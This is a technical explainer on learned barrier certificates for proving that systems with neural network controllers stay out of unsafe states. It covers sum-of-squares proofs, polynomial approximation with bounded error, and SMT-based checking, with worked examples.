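# Learned barrier certificates for systems with neural networks: how safety invariants are found and proved

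## What a barrier certificate proves, and how it is an inductive invariant

A barrier certificate is a function that proves a dynamical system safe. It assigns a number to every state of the system, at most 0 on the states the system can reach and positive on the states it must avoid, so the surface where the number equals 0 separates the two. Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2004), took the idea from the validation of nonlinear models and applied it to hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete jumps. The method is useful because nonlinear differential equations seldom have solutions that can be written down, and the exact set of reachable states is usually no easier to describe. Checking a barrier certificate takes only the equations and some calculus.

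A barrier certificate resembles an older tool from program verification, the inductive invariant, which is a set of states that contains every starting state and that no step of the program can leave. *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, a 2018 paper on vehicles and robots with neural parts, defines a barrier certificate as an "inductive invariant function" for a system in continuous time. Neural networks now appear in such systems as controllers, models of the physics and the certificates themselves. They change how one finds and checks a certificate, but not what it proves.

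### States, controllers and the closed loop

The state x of a system is a list of real numbers that describes it at one instant, such as the position and speed of a car. In continuous time, a differential equation x' = p(x, u) gives the rate of change of the state, where u is the control input. In discrete time, a difference equation gives the state at the next time step. Control engineers call the physical system the plant. A controller is a rule u = k(x) that computes the input from the state, and a neural controller uses a neural network to compute k. Plant and controller together form the closed loop, x' = f(x) with f(x) = p(x, k(x)), which has no free input. A safety problem also specifies a set of initial states, where the system may start, and a set of unsafe states, which it must never enter.

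Take the one-dimensional plant x' = x + u. With no control it runs away from 0: a start at x = 0.5 reaches x = 2 after about 1.4 units of time. Now add a neural controller with two neurons,

u = −2 ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(−x), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

Only the first neuron is active for positive x and only the second for negative x, but u = −2x in both cases. The closed loop is therefore x' = x − 2x = −x. Suppose the initial states satisfy |x| ≤ 0.5 and the unsafe states satisfy |x| ≥ 2. The system is safe because the solution is x(t) = x(0)e^(−t), so |x| never exceeds 0.5. A barrier certificate lets us prove this without solving the equation.

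### The conditions in continuous time

The third of the conditions below uses the Lie derivative of B, the rate at which B changes as the state moves. It equals the gradient of B times the vector field, ∇B(x)·f(x). A continuously differentiable function B is a barrier certificate for x' = f(x) if

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x;
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x;
3. ∇B(x)·f(x) < 0 for every state x with B(x) = 0.

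*Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020) and *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) use this strict form. Many papers flip the sign of B and treat the states with B ≥ 0 as the safe side. Replacing B with −B converts one form into the other.

A short proof by contradiction shows that the conditions guarantee safety. Suppose a trajectory x(t) starts in an initial state and reaches an unsafe state at time T. Let b(t) = B(x(t)), so b(0) ≤ 0 and b(T) > 0. Let s be the last time before T at which b is at most 0. Since b is continuous, b(s) = 0, and b is positive from just after s until T. Its derivative at s therefore cannot be negative. But that derivative is the Lie derivative of B at a state where B = 0, which condition 3 requires to be negative, so no such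 trajectory exists. *HHLPy* (2022), a verification tool for hybrid systems, justifies its barrier rule with essentially this argument.

The argument works for any T, so the conclusion holds for as long as the trajectory exists. However, software usually checks the conditions only on a bounded region, and Prajna and Jadbabaie's statement accordingly covers only trajectories that stay inside the region under study. If B is also positive on the region's boundary, no trajectory starting in the initial set can leave, because it would have to reach the boundary first. If a disturbance acts on the plant, condition 3 must hold for every value the disturbance can take.

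In the example, B(x) = x² − 1 satisfies all three conditions. B is at most −0.75 on the initial states and at least 3 on the unsafe states. Its Lie derivative is 2x·(−x) = −2x², which equals −2 at both points of the zero level set (where B = 0), x = 1 and x = −1. The system therefore cannot leave the interval from −1 to 1.

That interval is larger than necessary, since a system that starts within 0.5 of the origin never leaves that range. The function x² − c would work equally well for any c from 0.25 up to, but not including, 4. This slack makes the method workable. The exact reachable set is the smallest invariant, as Sogokon, Mitsch and colleagues point out in *Pegasus* (2020), but it rarely has a simple description. A certificate can use any invariant that contains the reachable states and excludes the unsafe ones.

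A barrier certificate proves only that the system avoids unsafe states. A controller that holds the system in its initial state is safe but never moves toward its goal. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies*, therefore train a second function alongside the barrier, similar to the Lyapunov functions of stability theory, to show that the system also reaches its goal.

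### The conditions in discrete time

When time moves in steps, with next state F(x), conditions 1 and 2 stay as they are and the third becomes an implication:

if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(F(x)) ≤ 0.

Safety follows by induction. B is at most 0 at the start, and if it is at most 0 after t steps, it is at most 0 after t + 1 steps. B is therefore never positive, so the state is never unsafe. The proof uses no derivative, and B need not be continuous.

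We can discretize the example with a time step of 0.1 by approximating the motion over each step as a straight line. The next state is then x + 0.1(x + u) = 0.9x. We use B(x) = |x| − 1 as the certificate. Because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), B is a small ReLU network with the same two neurons as the controller but different output weights. It is at most −0.5 on the initial states and at least 1 on the unsafe ones. If |x| ≤ 1, the next state has absolute value at most 0.9, so B is at most −0.1 there.

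Papers often replace the implication with a single inequality, which suits optimisation better. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires B(F(x)) ≤ λB(x) at every state outside the unsafe set, for some constant λ between 0 and 1. If B(x) ≤ 0, the right-hand side is at most 0, so the implication follows. The inequality is stricter than safety requires because it also constrains states with B > 0 that the system never visits. In the example, it holds for λ from 0.8 to 1 but fails at states close to |x| = 2 for any smaller λ, although the system and the function are unchanged.

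In continuous time, checking the boundary B = 0 is enough because a trajectory has to pass through it to get out, but a discrete step can jump across. If the time step in the example were 2.5 instead of 0.1, the next state would be −1.5x, and a trajectory starting at 0.5 would go to −0.75, 1.125, −1.69 and then 2.53, which is unsafe. The certificate x² − 1 is still correct for the differential equation, but a proof for one system does not carry over to the other.

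### Initiation, consecution and safety

In discrete time, the closed loop is a program that sets x to an initial value and then repeats x := F(x) forever. Verifying such a loop relies on three requirements, which *Inferring Inductive Invariants from Phase Structures* (2019) lists as initiation, consecution and safety. The barrier conditions match these one for one, with the set of states where B ≤ 0 as the invariant.

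| Requirement on an invariant | Meaning for a program | Barrier condition |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Every initial state is in the set | B ≤ 0 on initial states |
| Consecution | A step from inside the set ends inside it | Discrete time: B(x) ≤ 0 implies B(F(x)) ≤ 0. Continuous time: the Lie derivative is negative where B = 0 |
| Safety | No state in the set is bad | B > 0 on unsafe states |

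Ordinary induction needs a next state, and continuous time has none. Ghorbal and Sogokon (2020), in *Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets*, instead use real induction, a version of the principle for the real line. A property holds at all times from 0 onwards if (a) it holds at time 0, (b) whenever it holds at some moment, it holds for a short while afterwards, and (c) whenever it holds throughout a stretch just before some moment, it holds at that moment too. Let the property be "B(x(t)) ≤ 0". The initial condition gives (a). For (b), if B is strictly below 0, continuity keeps it there for a while, and if B equals 0, the negative Lie derivative makes it decrease. Requirement (c) always holds, because a limit of numbers that are at most 0 is at most 0. Condition 3 is therefore the induction step.

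Sogokon and colleagues write the same pattern as a rule of logic with three premises: the initial states lie in a set I, the flow of the differential equation preserves I, and I lies in the safe states. They describe safety problems for differential equations as continuous counterparts of Hoare triples, the classical notation for what a program guarantees when it ends, given what held when it started.

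*Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) begins from a principle looser than induction, that B should be at most 0 on all reachable states and positive on all unsafe ones. Any such function would establish safety, but checking it requires knowing the reachable states, which barrier certificates are meant to avoid computing. For x' = −x, take the set made of two separate intervals, from −0.5 to 0.5 and from 1 to 1.5. It contains every reachable state and no unsafe one, so it is true that the state is always in this set. But the set is not inductive, because a state at 1.2 would drift below 1 and leave it. No trajectory from the initial states ever visits 1.2, but a local check cannot take that into account. Verifiers therefore reject many true statements about a system, and the search is for one that is true and still holds after a step from every state it allows. *Compositional Inductive Invariant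 Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) notes that for software such invariants can be very large even when the system is small.

### Why the inequality has to be strict

Condition 3 is too weak if it only requires the Lie derivative to be non-positive on the zero level set. Prajna and Jadbabaie's first theorem in 2004 used this relaxed condition and is false as stated. A counterexample is the system x' = 1, whose state moves to the right at constant speed, with initial state −1 and unsafe states from 1 upwards. The function B(x) = x³ is −1 at the initial state and at least 1 on the unsafe states. Its zero level set is the single point x = 0, where the Lie derivative is 3x²·1 = 0, so B satisfies the relaxed condition. But the system reaches the unsafe state 1 after two units of time.

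The test fails because the gradient of x³ is 0 at x = 0. Ghorbal, Sogokon and Platzer (2015) observe in *A Hierarchy of Proof Rules for Checking Positive Invariance* that wherever the gradient vanishes, the Lie derivative is 0 for any vector field. The test would therefore give the same result for x' = 1000 as for x' = −1, so it provides no information about the motion at the one point where the proof needs it. The strict inequality excludes this case because it requires the Lie derivative to be less than 0.

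Another repair is to keep "not positive" but require it at every state in the region instead of only where B = 0. B then never increases along any trajectory, which is enough to prove safety. The function x³ fails this test, since 3x² is positive everywhere except at 0. Prajna and Jadbabaie give this version as well. Any weighted average of two functions that pass also passes, so the certificates form a convex set, which allows a direct search by convex optimisation (sum-of-squares search for polynomials). The drawback is that the condition also constrains B at states that have no bearing on safety.

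Another repair keeps the check on the boundary and also requires the gradient of B to be non-zero there. By Nagumo's theorem of 1942, as Ghorbal and Sogokon present it, the set where B ≤ 0 is then invariant exactly when the Lie derivative is at most 0 on its boundary, provided the differential equation has unique solutions. This condition accepts some valid certificates that the strict test rejects. For example, a point circling the origin, with x' = y and y' = −x, never leaves the unit disc if it starts there, but B = x² + y² − 1 fails the strict test because its Lie derivative is 0 at every state. The strict test is still usually worth using for learned certificates, since it spares the verifier from proving a separate gradient condition and training can aim for a small margin below 0 anyway.

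### Control barrier functions

So far the controller has been fixed. A control barrier function drops that assumption: at every state in the region some admissible input must keep the system inside, and the function does not say which controller will choose it. In the form that Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, give, for every state x there must be an admissible u with

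∇B(x)·p(x, u) ≤ −α(B(x)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, often just γB for a positive constant γ. Inside the safe set B is negative, the right-hand side is positive, and B may rise, but by less and less as the state nears the boundary. Outside, B must fall. Any controller that respects the inequality everywhere is safe: if B rose above 0, it would have to do so while its derivative was negative.

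For the plant x' = x + u and B = x² − 1, the inequality at x = 1 is 2(1 + u) ≤ 0, so the input must be −1 or lower. The neural controller supplies −2. If the actuator could deliver only inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, no allowed input would satisfy the inequality, and B would not be a control barrier function for that plant. Better training of the controller would not change this. This is why the definition includes input limits.

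If the input u enters the plant's dynamics linearly, the inequality is linear in u, and a computer can enforce it while the system runs. At each moment, the computer solves a small quadratic program to find the input that satisfies the inequality and is closest to the one the controller proposed. With γ = 1 and x = 0.9, the example allows inputs up to about −0.79. A proposal of −1.8, from the neural controller above, goes through unchanged, and a proposal of 0 becomes −0.79. This filter makes an unverified controller safe if B and the model are both correct. Dawson and colleagues warn that when the program must also steer the system towards a goal, the system can get stuck where no safe direction leads closer to it.

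### Where neural networks enter, and why training proves nothing by itself

The expression to control is ∇B(x)·p(x, k(x)), and B, p and k can each be a neural network. When k is a network, as in the example and in the work of Lv and colleagues, the verifier has to bound the network's output over whole regions of states. When p is a network fitted to measurements, the proof applies to the fitted model and extends to the physical system only with a bound on the model's error. In the continuous example, the gradient of B has size 2 at the boundary and the Lie derivative is −2, so the proof still holds for any error in x' smaller than 1. When B is a network, the set where B = 0 has no simple formula, and Kranzlmüller and colleagues note that it changes with every weight update during training.

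A certificate's validity does not depend on where it came from. The theorem prover KeYmaera X rechecks every invariant that the generator Pegasus supplies, so a bug in the generator cannot produce a false proof. *LLM2Cert* (2026) takes its candidates from a language model and checks them with SMT solvers (programs that decide whether a logical formula over numbers has a solution) and the proof checker Lean. A trained network is also a candidate that must be checked.

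Training alone does not prove that B is a certificate, as the loss function of Jin and colleagues shows. Their ideal loss takes the worst violation of each condition over all states, and if it is 0, B is a certificate. Computing a worst case over a network is hard, so they train on a substitute that averages over sampled states and penalises the average only if it has the wrong sign. This substitute can be 0 even when a sampled state violates a condition. For example, two sampled initial states with B = −3 and B = 1 average to −1 and incur no penalty, although the second violates condition 1.

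Penalising each sample separately fixes that, but it leaves the states between the samples unchecked. In the discrete example, three ReLU neurons added to the controller can produce a narrow spike, an extra input that is 0 up to x = 0.30, climbs to 20 at x = 0.305 and is 0 again from x = 0.31. B = |x| − 1 still satisfies every condition at all 601 multiples of 0.01 from −3 to 3, because the spike is 0 at each of them. Yet from x = 0.305, a permitted initial state, the next state is about 2.27, so the system is unsafe after one step. The strict condition in continuous time is even harder to check by sampling, because it applies only on the zero level set, where a random sample almost never lands.

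Finite samples can support a proof if there is a limit on how much the result can change between them. Without the spike, the next state changes by at most 0.9 times any change in x, and every state is within 0.005 of a tested one. B after the step can then exceed its value after the step from the nearest tested state by at most 0.0045. This is far less than the margin of 0.1, so the 201 tests from −1 to 1 do prove consecution. With the spike, the factor rises from 0.9 to about 401 and the possible change to about 2, which is more than the margin, so the calculation correctly fails to prove consecution. Lv and colleagues use this type of bound, called a Lipschitz constant, to reduce their conditions to a finite grid. Kranzlmüller and colleagues compute the loss over sets that enclose all possible outputs instead of over points, so a loss of 0 is itself a proof.

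## Replacing the neural controller by a polynomial for a sum-of-squares proof

If the plant, the controller and B are all polynomials, the barrier conditions can be proved algebraically for every state, without samples or Lipschitz constants. Prajna and Jadbabaie found their certificates this way in 2004, by searching for polynomials that are sums of squares. A neural controller is not a polynomial, so the method does not apply directly. The usual remedy is to replace the network with a polynomial, bound the difference between the two, and prove safety for every controller within that bound of the polynomial.

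### From an inequality to a semidefinite program

A polynomial is a sum of squares (SOS) if it equals h₁² + … + hₛ² for some polynomials h₁, …, hₛ. These squares prove that it is never negative. *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (Ren and Zhao, 2026) describes the standard way to find them. The method collects all monomials up to half the degree of the polynomial q in a vector m(x), then looks for a symmetric matrix W, the Gram matrix, such that q(x) = m(x)ᵀW m(x) and W has no negative eigenvalue. Matching coefficients on the two sides turns the first condition into linear equations in the entries of W, so finding W is a semidefinite program, a convex problem for which good solvers exist. For x² − 2xe + e², the vector (x, e) suffices, and W has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Its eigenvalues are 0 and 2, and it gives the square (x − e)².

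Barrier conditions have to hold only on certain sets. Suppose inequalities g₁ ≥ 0, …, gₖ ≥ 0 describe the set, and look for an identity

q = σ₀ + σ₁g₁ + … + σₖgₖ,

where every σ is itself SOS. The σ's in front of the g's are called multipliers. On the set, each term on the right is at least 0, so q is too. Off the set the g's may be negative, and the identity leaves q free. In the running example the initial states satisfy 0.25 − x² ≥ 0 and the unsafe states satisfy x² − 4 ≥ 0. For B = x² − 1,

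−B = 0.75 + (0.25 − x²) and B = 3 + (x² − 4).

With both multipliers equal to 1, these two identities prove initiation and safety, and anyone can check them by expanding the brackets.

Putinar proved in 1993 that every polynomial strictly positive on such a set has an identity of this kind, provided the set is bounded and its description meets a technical condition. But his theorem gives no useful limit on the degree of the multipliers, and the known bound is exponential in the number of variables. The method is sound but not complete, because software fixes a degree in advance, so a search can fail even though B is a certificate, if the proof needs multipliers of higher degree.

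The third barrier condition applies where B = 0. A multiplier on an equation can have either sign, because it multiplies zero. Ren and Zhao therefore ask that

−∇B·f + λB − (φ₁ψ₁ + … + φᵣψᵣ) − η

be SOS, where the inequalities ψᵢ ≥ 0 describe the region under study, the φᵢ are SOS multipliers, η is a small positive constant and λ is any polynomial. Wherever B = 0 inside the region, the Lie derivative is then at most −η.

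### Why fixing a multiplier makes the search convex

If B is given, every unknown in these expressions appears linearly, and checking B takes three separate semidefinite programs. If B is also unknown, the product λB multiplies the unknown coefficients of λ by those of B, and the problem becomes a bilinear matrix inequality. Such problems are NP-hard in general, and practical solvers can stop without finding a solution even when one exists.

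Fixing λ beforehand removes the product and makes the search convex again. With λ = 0 the condition requires B to fall everywhere in the region, which is the convex variant from 2004 with a strict inequality. However, the search cannot find a certificate that works only with some other λ.

As a compromise, Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2026) alternate between two steps in *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting*. They first solve for B while holding fixed the controller and the multipliers that form products with B. They then hold B fixed and solve for the controller and those multipliers. An extra constraint makes each new certified set contain the previous one. The search can still stop improving early, and it needs a feasible starting point.

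The sum-of-squares program is convex, but it grows quickly with the number of variables and the degree of the polynomial. For a polynomial of degree 2d in n variables, the Gram matrix has one row for each monomial of degree at most d, or (n + d)!/(n! d!) rows in total. That is 6 rows for degree 4 in two variables, 66 for degree 4 in ten variables and 1,001 for degree 8 in ten variables. *Formal Synthesis of Barrier Certificates Using Fourier Kolmogorov-Arnold Network* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites poor scaling and the limited range of shapes a polynomial can take as reasons to use neural certificates instead.

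### Treating the controller's error as a disturbance

The substitution for a neural controller k has four steps.

1. Choose a polynomial p that approximates k on the region.
2. Find a number ε with |k(x) − p(x)| ≤ ε at every state x in the region.
3. Replace the input k(x) by p(x) + e, where e is a new variable that may take any value from −ε to ε.
4. Prove the barrier conditions for all x and all such e, using ε² − e² ≥ 0 as one more inequality with its own multiplier.

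Step 4 covers the real controller, among many others, because its error at each state is some admissible e. The proof never uses the fact that e depends on x. It is sound whether p comes from least-squares regression, Chebyshev interpolation, the Bernstein polynomials below or any other method, as long as ε is a correct bound on the error. Chaubey and colleagues note that some earlier work on non-polynomial dynamics left the approximation error out of the conditions, and such a proof covers only the polynomial model.

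In the running example, suppose we know only that the controller lies within ε of −2x. The closed loop is x' = x + (−2x + e) = −x + e, and the Lie derivative of B = x² − 1 is −2x² + 2xe. Its negative satisfies

2x² − 2xe = (x − e)² + (x² − 1) + (ε² − e²) + (1 − ε²).

The first term is a square, the second is 0 on the boundary, the third is at least 0 for every admissible error, and the fourth is a positive constant when ε < 1. The system is therefore safe for every ε below 1, the same limit as for an error in the plant model.

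This example is small enough to solve the semidefinite program by hand, which shows what the choice of λ does. Take λ and the multiplier φ of ε² − e² to be constants. The expression that must be SOS is then

(2 + λ)x² − 2xe + φe² − (λ + φε² + η).

This polynomial is SOS exactly when φ ≥ 0, λ ≥ −2, (2 + λ)φ ≥ 1 and λ + φε² + η ≤ 0. With λ = −1 and φ = 1 this gives the identity above, which works up to ε = 1. Fixing λ = −1.5 would require φ ≥ 2, and the proof would then work only for ε below about 0.87. Setting λ = 0 makes the proof fail for every ε, because it forbids any rise in B. Close to x = 0 the error can push the state outwards, which makes B rise but is harmless.

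If ε is too loose, no choice of multiplier can make the proof succeed. At x = 1 with e = 1 the motion stops, so B = x² − 1 fails for ε = 1. A wider certificate x² − c tolerates errors smaller than √c, but c must stay below 4, so no certificate of this form works for ε = 2. For ε = 2.5, no certificate of any form exists, because the input −2x + 2.5 carries the state from 0.5 to the unsafe state 2 in about 1.4 units of time. The actual controller, which is exactly −2x, is still safe.

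### How to obtain a sound error bound

Bernstein polynomials are a common choice for p because they come with an error theory that requires no derivatives of the network. For a function k on the interval from 0 to 1, the Bernstein polynomial of degree d is the sum over j = 0, …, d of

k(j/d) · C(d, j) · xʲ(1 − x)ᵈ⁻ʲ,

where C(d, j) is the binomial coefficient. Computing it takes only d + 1 evaluations of the network. With several state variables one uses a grid of evaluations and a product of such factors, and a linear change of variables extends the formula to any box.

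Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *ReachNN*, derive two bounds on the error. Both start from a Lipschitz constant L for the network, which they obtain by multiplying one constant per layer. A ReLU or tanh layer with weight matrix W contributes at most the norm of W, and a sigmoid layer at most a quarter of it. They tighten these factors by computing which inputs each neuron can receive on the box, since a ReLU neuron that stays inactive contributes nothing. On a box with m sides of lengths w₁, …, wₘ, the a priori bound is

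(L/2) · √(1/d₁ + … + 1/dₘ) · (longest side).

The sampling bound divides side i into pᵢ equal parts, measures the error at the centre of each cell and adds an allowance for the rest of the cell:

L · √((w₁/p₁)² + … + (wₘ/pₘ)²) + (largest measured error).

Sampling usually gives a much tighter bound. For the two-neuron controller of the running example, the product of the layer norms is √2 · 2√2 = 4, although the true Lipschitz constant is 2. On the interval from −1 to 1, the a priori bound is 4/√d, which first falls below 1 at degree 17. But the Bernstein polynomial of degree 1 is already −2x, and the measured errors are all 0. The sampling bound at degree 1 is therefore 8/p, or 0.89 with p = 9 evaluations. The identity above then proves the system safe.

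The argument for the sampling bound has a gap in more than one dimension, because it relies on a Bernstein polynomial having the same Lipschitz constant as the function it approximates. This is guaranteed only for one variable. For example, the distance from the origin has Lipschitz constant 1 on the unit square, but its Bernstein polynomial of degree 1 in each variable has slope √2 at the origin. If L is the function's Lipschitz constant and m is the number of variables, bounding the polynomial's constant by √m·L instead of L closes the gap. This multiplies the allowance by (1 + √m)/2, about 1.2 for two variables.

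Wang, Huang and Zhu (2020) make a different mistake in *Energy-Efficient Control Adaptation with Safety Guarantees for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, saying that the Bernstein approximation error is 0 for a polynomial controller of the same degree. The degree-2 Bernstein polynomial of x² is (x² + x)/2, which is off by 1/8 at x = 0.5. Setting ε to 0 on this basis could lead to a false proof that an unsafe system is safe.

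Huang and colleagues used their bounds to enclose the states that a system can reach in a fixed number of control steps. A selection of their results:

| System | Widths of initial box | Activation | Degree per variable | Error bound ε | Run time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 states, 20 neurons per hidden layer | 0.1 | ReLU | 1 | 0.0010 | 3,184 |
| | | sigmoid | 3 | 0.0077 | 779 |
| 3 states, 100 neurons per hidden layer | 0.02 | ReLU | 1 | 0.0040 | 5,487 |
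| | | sigmoid | 2 | 0.0039 | 8,842 |
| 4 states, 20 neurons per hidden layer | 0.02–0.03 | ReLU | 1 | 0.0097 | 7,842 |
| | | sigmoid | 1 | 0.0083 | 32,499 |

In the ReLU runs with two and three states, almost all of the error bound comes from the allowance for states between samples. On another two-state system, the polynomial's measured error in approximating the ReLU network was around 10⁻¹² on the initial box, presumably because the network is linear there, but the verification used a bound of 0.009. Treating the network as a black box is also slow, whereas Sherlock, which handles only ReLU networks, verified the three-state ReLU system in 12 seconds.

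These errors are small because the boxes are small. Reachability analysis can fit a new polynomial at every control step, around the states the system has reached by then, but a barrier certificate needs one bound that holds over the whole region. A larger region requires many more samples. Keeping the allowance below 0.01 with L = 10 takes about 80,000 samples for a two-dimensional box of width 0.2, 32 million for a two-dimensional box of width 4, and about 4 × 10¹⁵ for a four-dimensional box of width 4.

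Training can reduce L, which makes the error bound smaller. For a pendulum on a cart, Huang and colleagues started from a controller with a computed Lipschitz constant of 874.5, and the error bound became too large by the tenth control step. They trained a second network to imitate the first, with a penalty on the Lipschitz constant, which reduced it to 14.7. The analysis then worked, but it covers only the second network, so that network must be the one deployed.

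### Smaller boxes or higher degree

The a priori bound is proportional to the width of the box but falls only with the square root of the degree. Halving the box halves the bound, whereas achieving the same by degree means quadrupling it. Wang and colleagues therefore split the state space into boxes and fit a separate low-degree polynomial on each. They tested this on a Van der Pol oscillator, a two-state nonlinear system, in discrete time with a random disturbance. A network trained by reinforcement learning controls it, and both states must stay between −2 and 2. With the control input scaled to run from −1 to 1, their error bounds were:

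| Approximation | Degree per variable | Error bound ε |
|---|---|---|
| One polynomial | 3 | 0.27 |
| One polynomial | 5 | 0.169 |
| One polynomial | 7 | 0.163 |
| Three boxes, one polynomial each | 3 | 0.102 |

They add ε to the outside disturbance and solve a semidefinite program for a polynomial v whose set v ≤ 0 is invariant and safe. The program requires that v not increase in any step, for any admissible disturbance, and that v be positive outside the safe region. It minimises the integral of v to make the invariant set large. At ε = 0.27 the program returned an empty set. With the single polynomial of degree 7, it found an invariant set much smaller than the one found with three boxes, and took about 41 hours, compared with 2 hours for three boxes.

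The running time depends on how the degrees combine. In continuous time, the controller's degree adds to that of B in the Lie derivative, but in discrete time, v is evaluated at the next state, so the degrees multiply. A controller polynomial of degree 3 in each of two variables has total degree 6, so a quartic v becomes a polynomial of degree 24 after one step. With degree 7 in each variable, the result has degree 56. The polynomial's variables are the two states and the disturbance, so the full Gram matrix grows from 455 rows to 4,495.

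Wang and colleagues computed such a set for each of two networks and switched between the networks according to which set contained the state. All 500 test runs that started in the union of the two sets stayed safe, as the proof requires. From the same starting states, one network alone kept the system safe in 86.4% of runs and the other in 95.6%. Wang and colleagues expect both the polynomial approximation and the semidefinite program to cause trouble in higher dimensions.

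In *Synthesizing Barrier Certificates of Neural Network Controlled Continuous Systems via Approximations*, Sha, Chen and colleagues (2021) approximate the neural controller of a continuous-time system by a polynomial with bounded error. They use the approximated system to generate candidate barrier certificates, and SMT solvers then identify the real ones. The quality of the approximation is therefore less critical, provided the final check covers the original controller.

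### Learning B and checking it with sums of squares

The product λB is a problem only while both factors are unknown. If a learner supplies B, finding λ and the other multipliers is a convex problem, so no one has to guess λ in advance. The tool SynNBC, described in *Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Continuous Systems via Counterexample Guided Learning* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2023), trains a network as the candidate B, verifies it, and adds any counterexample to the training data. SOS methods accept only polynomials, so the network must compute one, which it does if its activation function is z², for example. A single neuron of this kind is enough to represent x² − 1. Each further layer of squares doubles the degree, so these networks are kept shallow.

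The original SynNBC takes the closed loop as given. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2024) extended it to systems with neural controllers in *Neural Barrier Certificates Synthesis of NN-Controlled Continuous Systems via Counterexample-Guided Learning*. They verify each candidate with three convex feasibility tests, one per barrier condition, instead of an SMT solver. According to Kranzlmüller and colleagues, SynNBC handles only polynomial dynamics and sets given as intervals. It fails on one benchmark whose unsafe region is bounded by a parabola, because no interval encloses that region tightly.

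Ren and Zhao replaced the learner with a language model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, on 100,000 pairs of a system and its certificate. To generate each pair, they first drew a random polynomial B, then built the dynamics f = −∇B + S∇B, where S is a random skew-symmetric matrix. The second term moves the state along the level sets of B, so the Lie derivative of B is −|∇B|², which is never positive. Given a new system, the model outputs a polynomial, which is accepted or rejected by solving three semidefinite programs.

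On 1,000 test systems with two to five states, this method found and proved a certificate in 61.0% of cases, in 1.8 seconds on average. PENBMI, which solves the bilinear problem directly, succeeded in 36.4% and took 24.5 seconds. FOSSIL 2.0, which trains a neural certificate and checks it with an SMT solver, succeeded in 58.7%. FOSSIL 2.0 was clearly the best with two states (95.2% against 81.6% for the language model) and the worst with five (24.3% against 50.0%). The test systems came from the same generator as the training data, which favours the language model, and none of them has a neural controller. PENBMI's result is still informative, because the generator built every test system around a polynomial certificate. Most of its failures therefore probably came from the search or from the low multiplier degree (2 in all the SOS programs).

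### Keeping the nonlinearity exact

The plant may not be polynomial either, but for some functions ε can be avoided. Chaubey and colleagues replace cos θ and sin θ with new state variables c and s. If θ changes at rate ω, then c' = −sω and s' = cω, which are polynomials. They add the equation c² + s² = 1 to the proof with its own multiplier. They compared this lifting with piecewise polynomial approximation on models of a turning vehicle and a multirotor aircraft. Lifting certified a larger part of the safe region with less computation than the finest approximation they tried.

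The approximation also had a defect that ε does not measure. The angles π and −π are the same heading, but a polynomial in θ can take different values at them. Before Chaubey and colleagues added a constraint that forces the values to agree, B had opposite signs at the two angles for 38.66% of 10,000 pairs of such states.

Lifting a neural controller, which means treating each neuron's output as a new variable, is less attractive. A tanh neuron y = tanh(z) has a polynomial derivative, y' = (1 − y²)z', but no polynomial equation relates y to z, so the SOS proof would have to cover every y between −1 and 1, whatever the value of z. ReLU is better suited, since y = ReLU(z) holds exactly when y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) uses multipliers on polynomial inequalities and equations that describe the closed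 loop, though it proves stability rather than safety.

The obstacle is again the number of variables. For a plant with two states and a controller with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, adding one variable per neuron increases the Gram matrix of a quartic from 6 rows to 946. Replacing the network with a polynomial adds only the variable e and gives 10 rows, but it requires finding a small enough ε.

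## A neural steering controller checked with an SMT solver

Some solvers accept sines and tanh directly, so neither the plant nor the controller has to be polynomial. In *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018), Tuncali, Kapinski, Ito and Deshmukh used one of these, the SMT solver dReal, for a car that a neural network steers along a straight path. They gave dReal the network's own formula, without a polynomial substitute or an error bound ε. They describe the work as the first attempt to verify a closed-loop model of this kind.

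### The car and its controller

The plant is a Dubins car, a simplified vehicle that moves at a constant speed V and can only change its heading. Two numbers describe its state: the distance d from the path and the angle θ between the car's heading and the path. For a straight path the equations simplify to

d' = V sin θ, θ' = −u,

where u is the turn rate that the network chooses. The network takes d and θ as inputs and has one hidden layer of tanh neurons, from 10 to 1,000 of them in different versions. Tuncali and colleagues trained it with an evolutionary search, which tried many settings of the weights in simulation and favoured those that followed a path with bends closely and with little steering. After training they froze the weights.

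The car starts with |d| ≤ 1 and |θ| ≤ π/16, about 11 degrees. It is unsafe if |d| reaches 5 or if |θ| comes within a small margin of 90 degrees.

### Fitting a candidate to simulations

The candidate has the form B = W − ℓ, where W is a quadratic function of the state and ℓ is a positive constant. Subtracting a constant does not change the gradient, so W can be found first and ℓ afterwards:

1. Simulate the closed loop from random starting states.
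2. Find coefficients for W that make it positive and decreasing along every simulated run.
3. Use dReal to search the region between the initial and unsafe sets for a state where W falls at a rate of 10⁻⁶ or less, or rises.
4. If dReal returns such a state, simulate from it, add the new run to the data and go back to step 2.
5. Otherwise choose ℓ so that the set W ≤ ℓ contains every initial state and no unsafe one, and confirm both with dReal.

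Step 2 is a linear program, even though the network is nonlinear. Suppose W = ad² + bdθ + cθ². The simulated states are plain numbers, so requiring W to be positive at each state and lower at the next one gives linear inequalities in a, b and c. For step 5, the region W ≤ ℓ is an ellipse, and simple geometry gives a range of values for ℓ. If dReal rejects one value, a binary search tries others. The procedure ends without a verdict if the linear program has no solution or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

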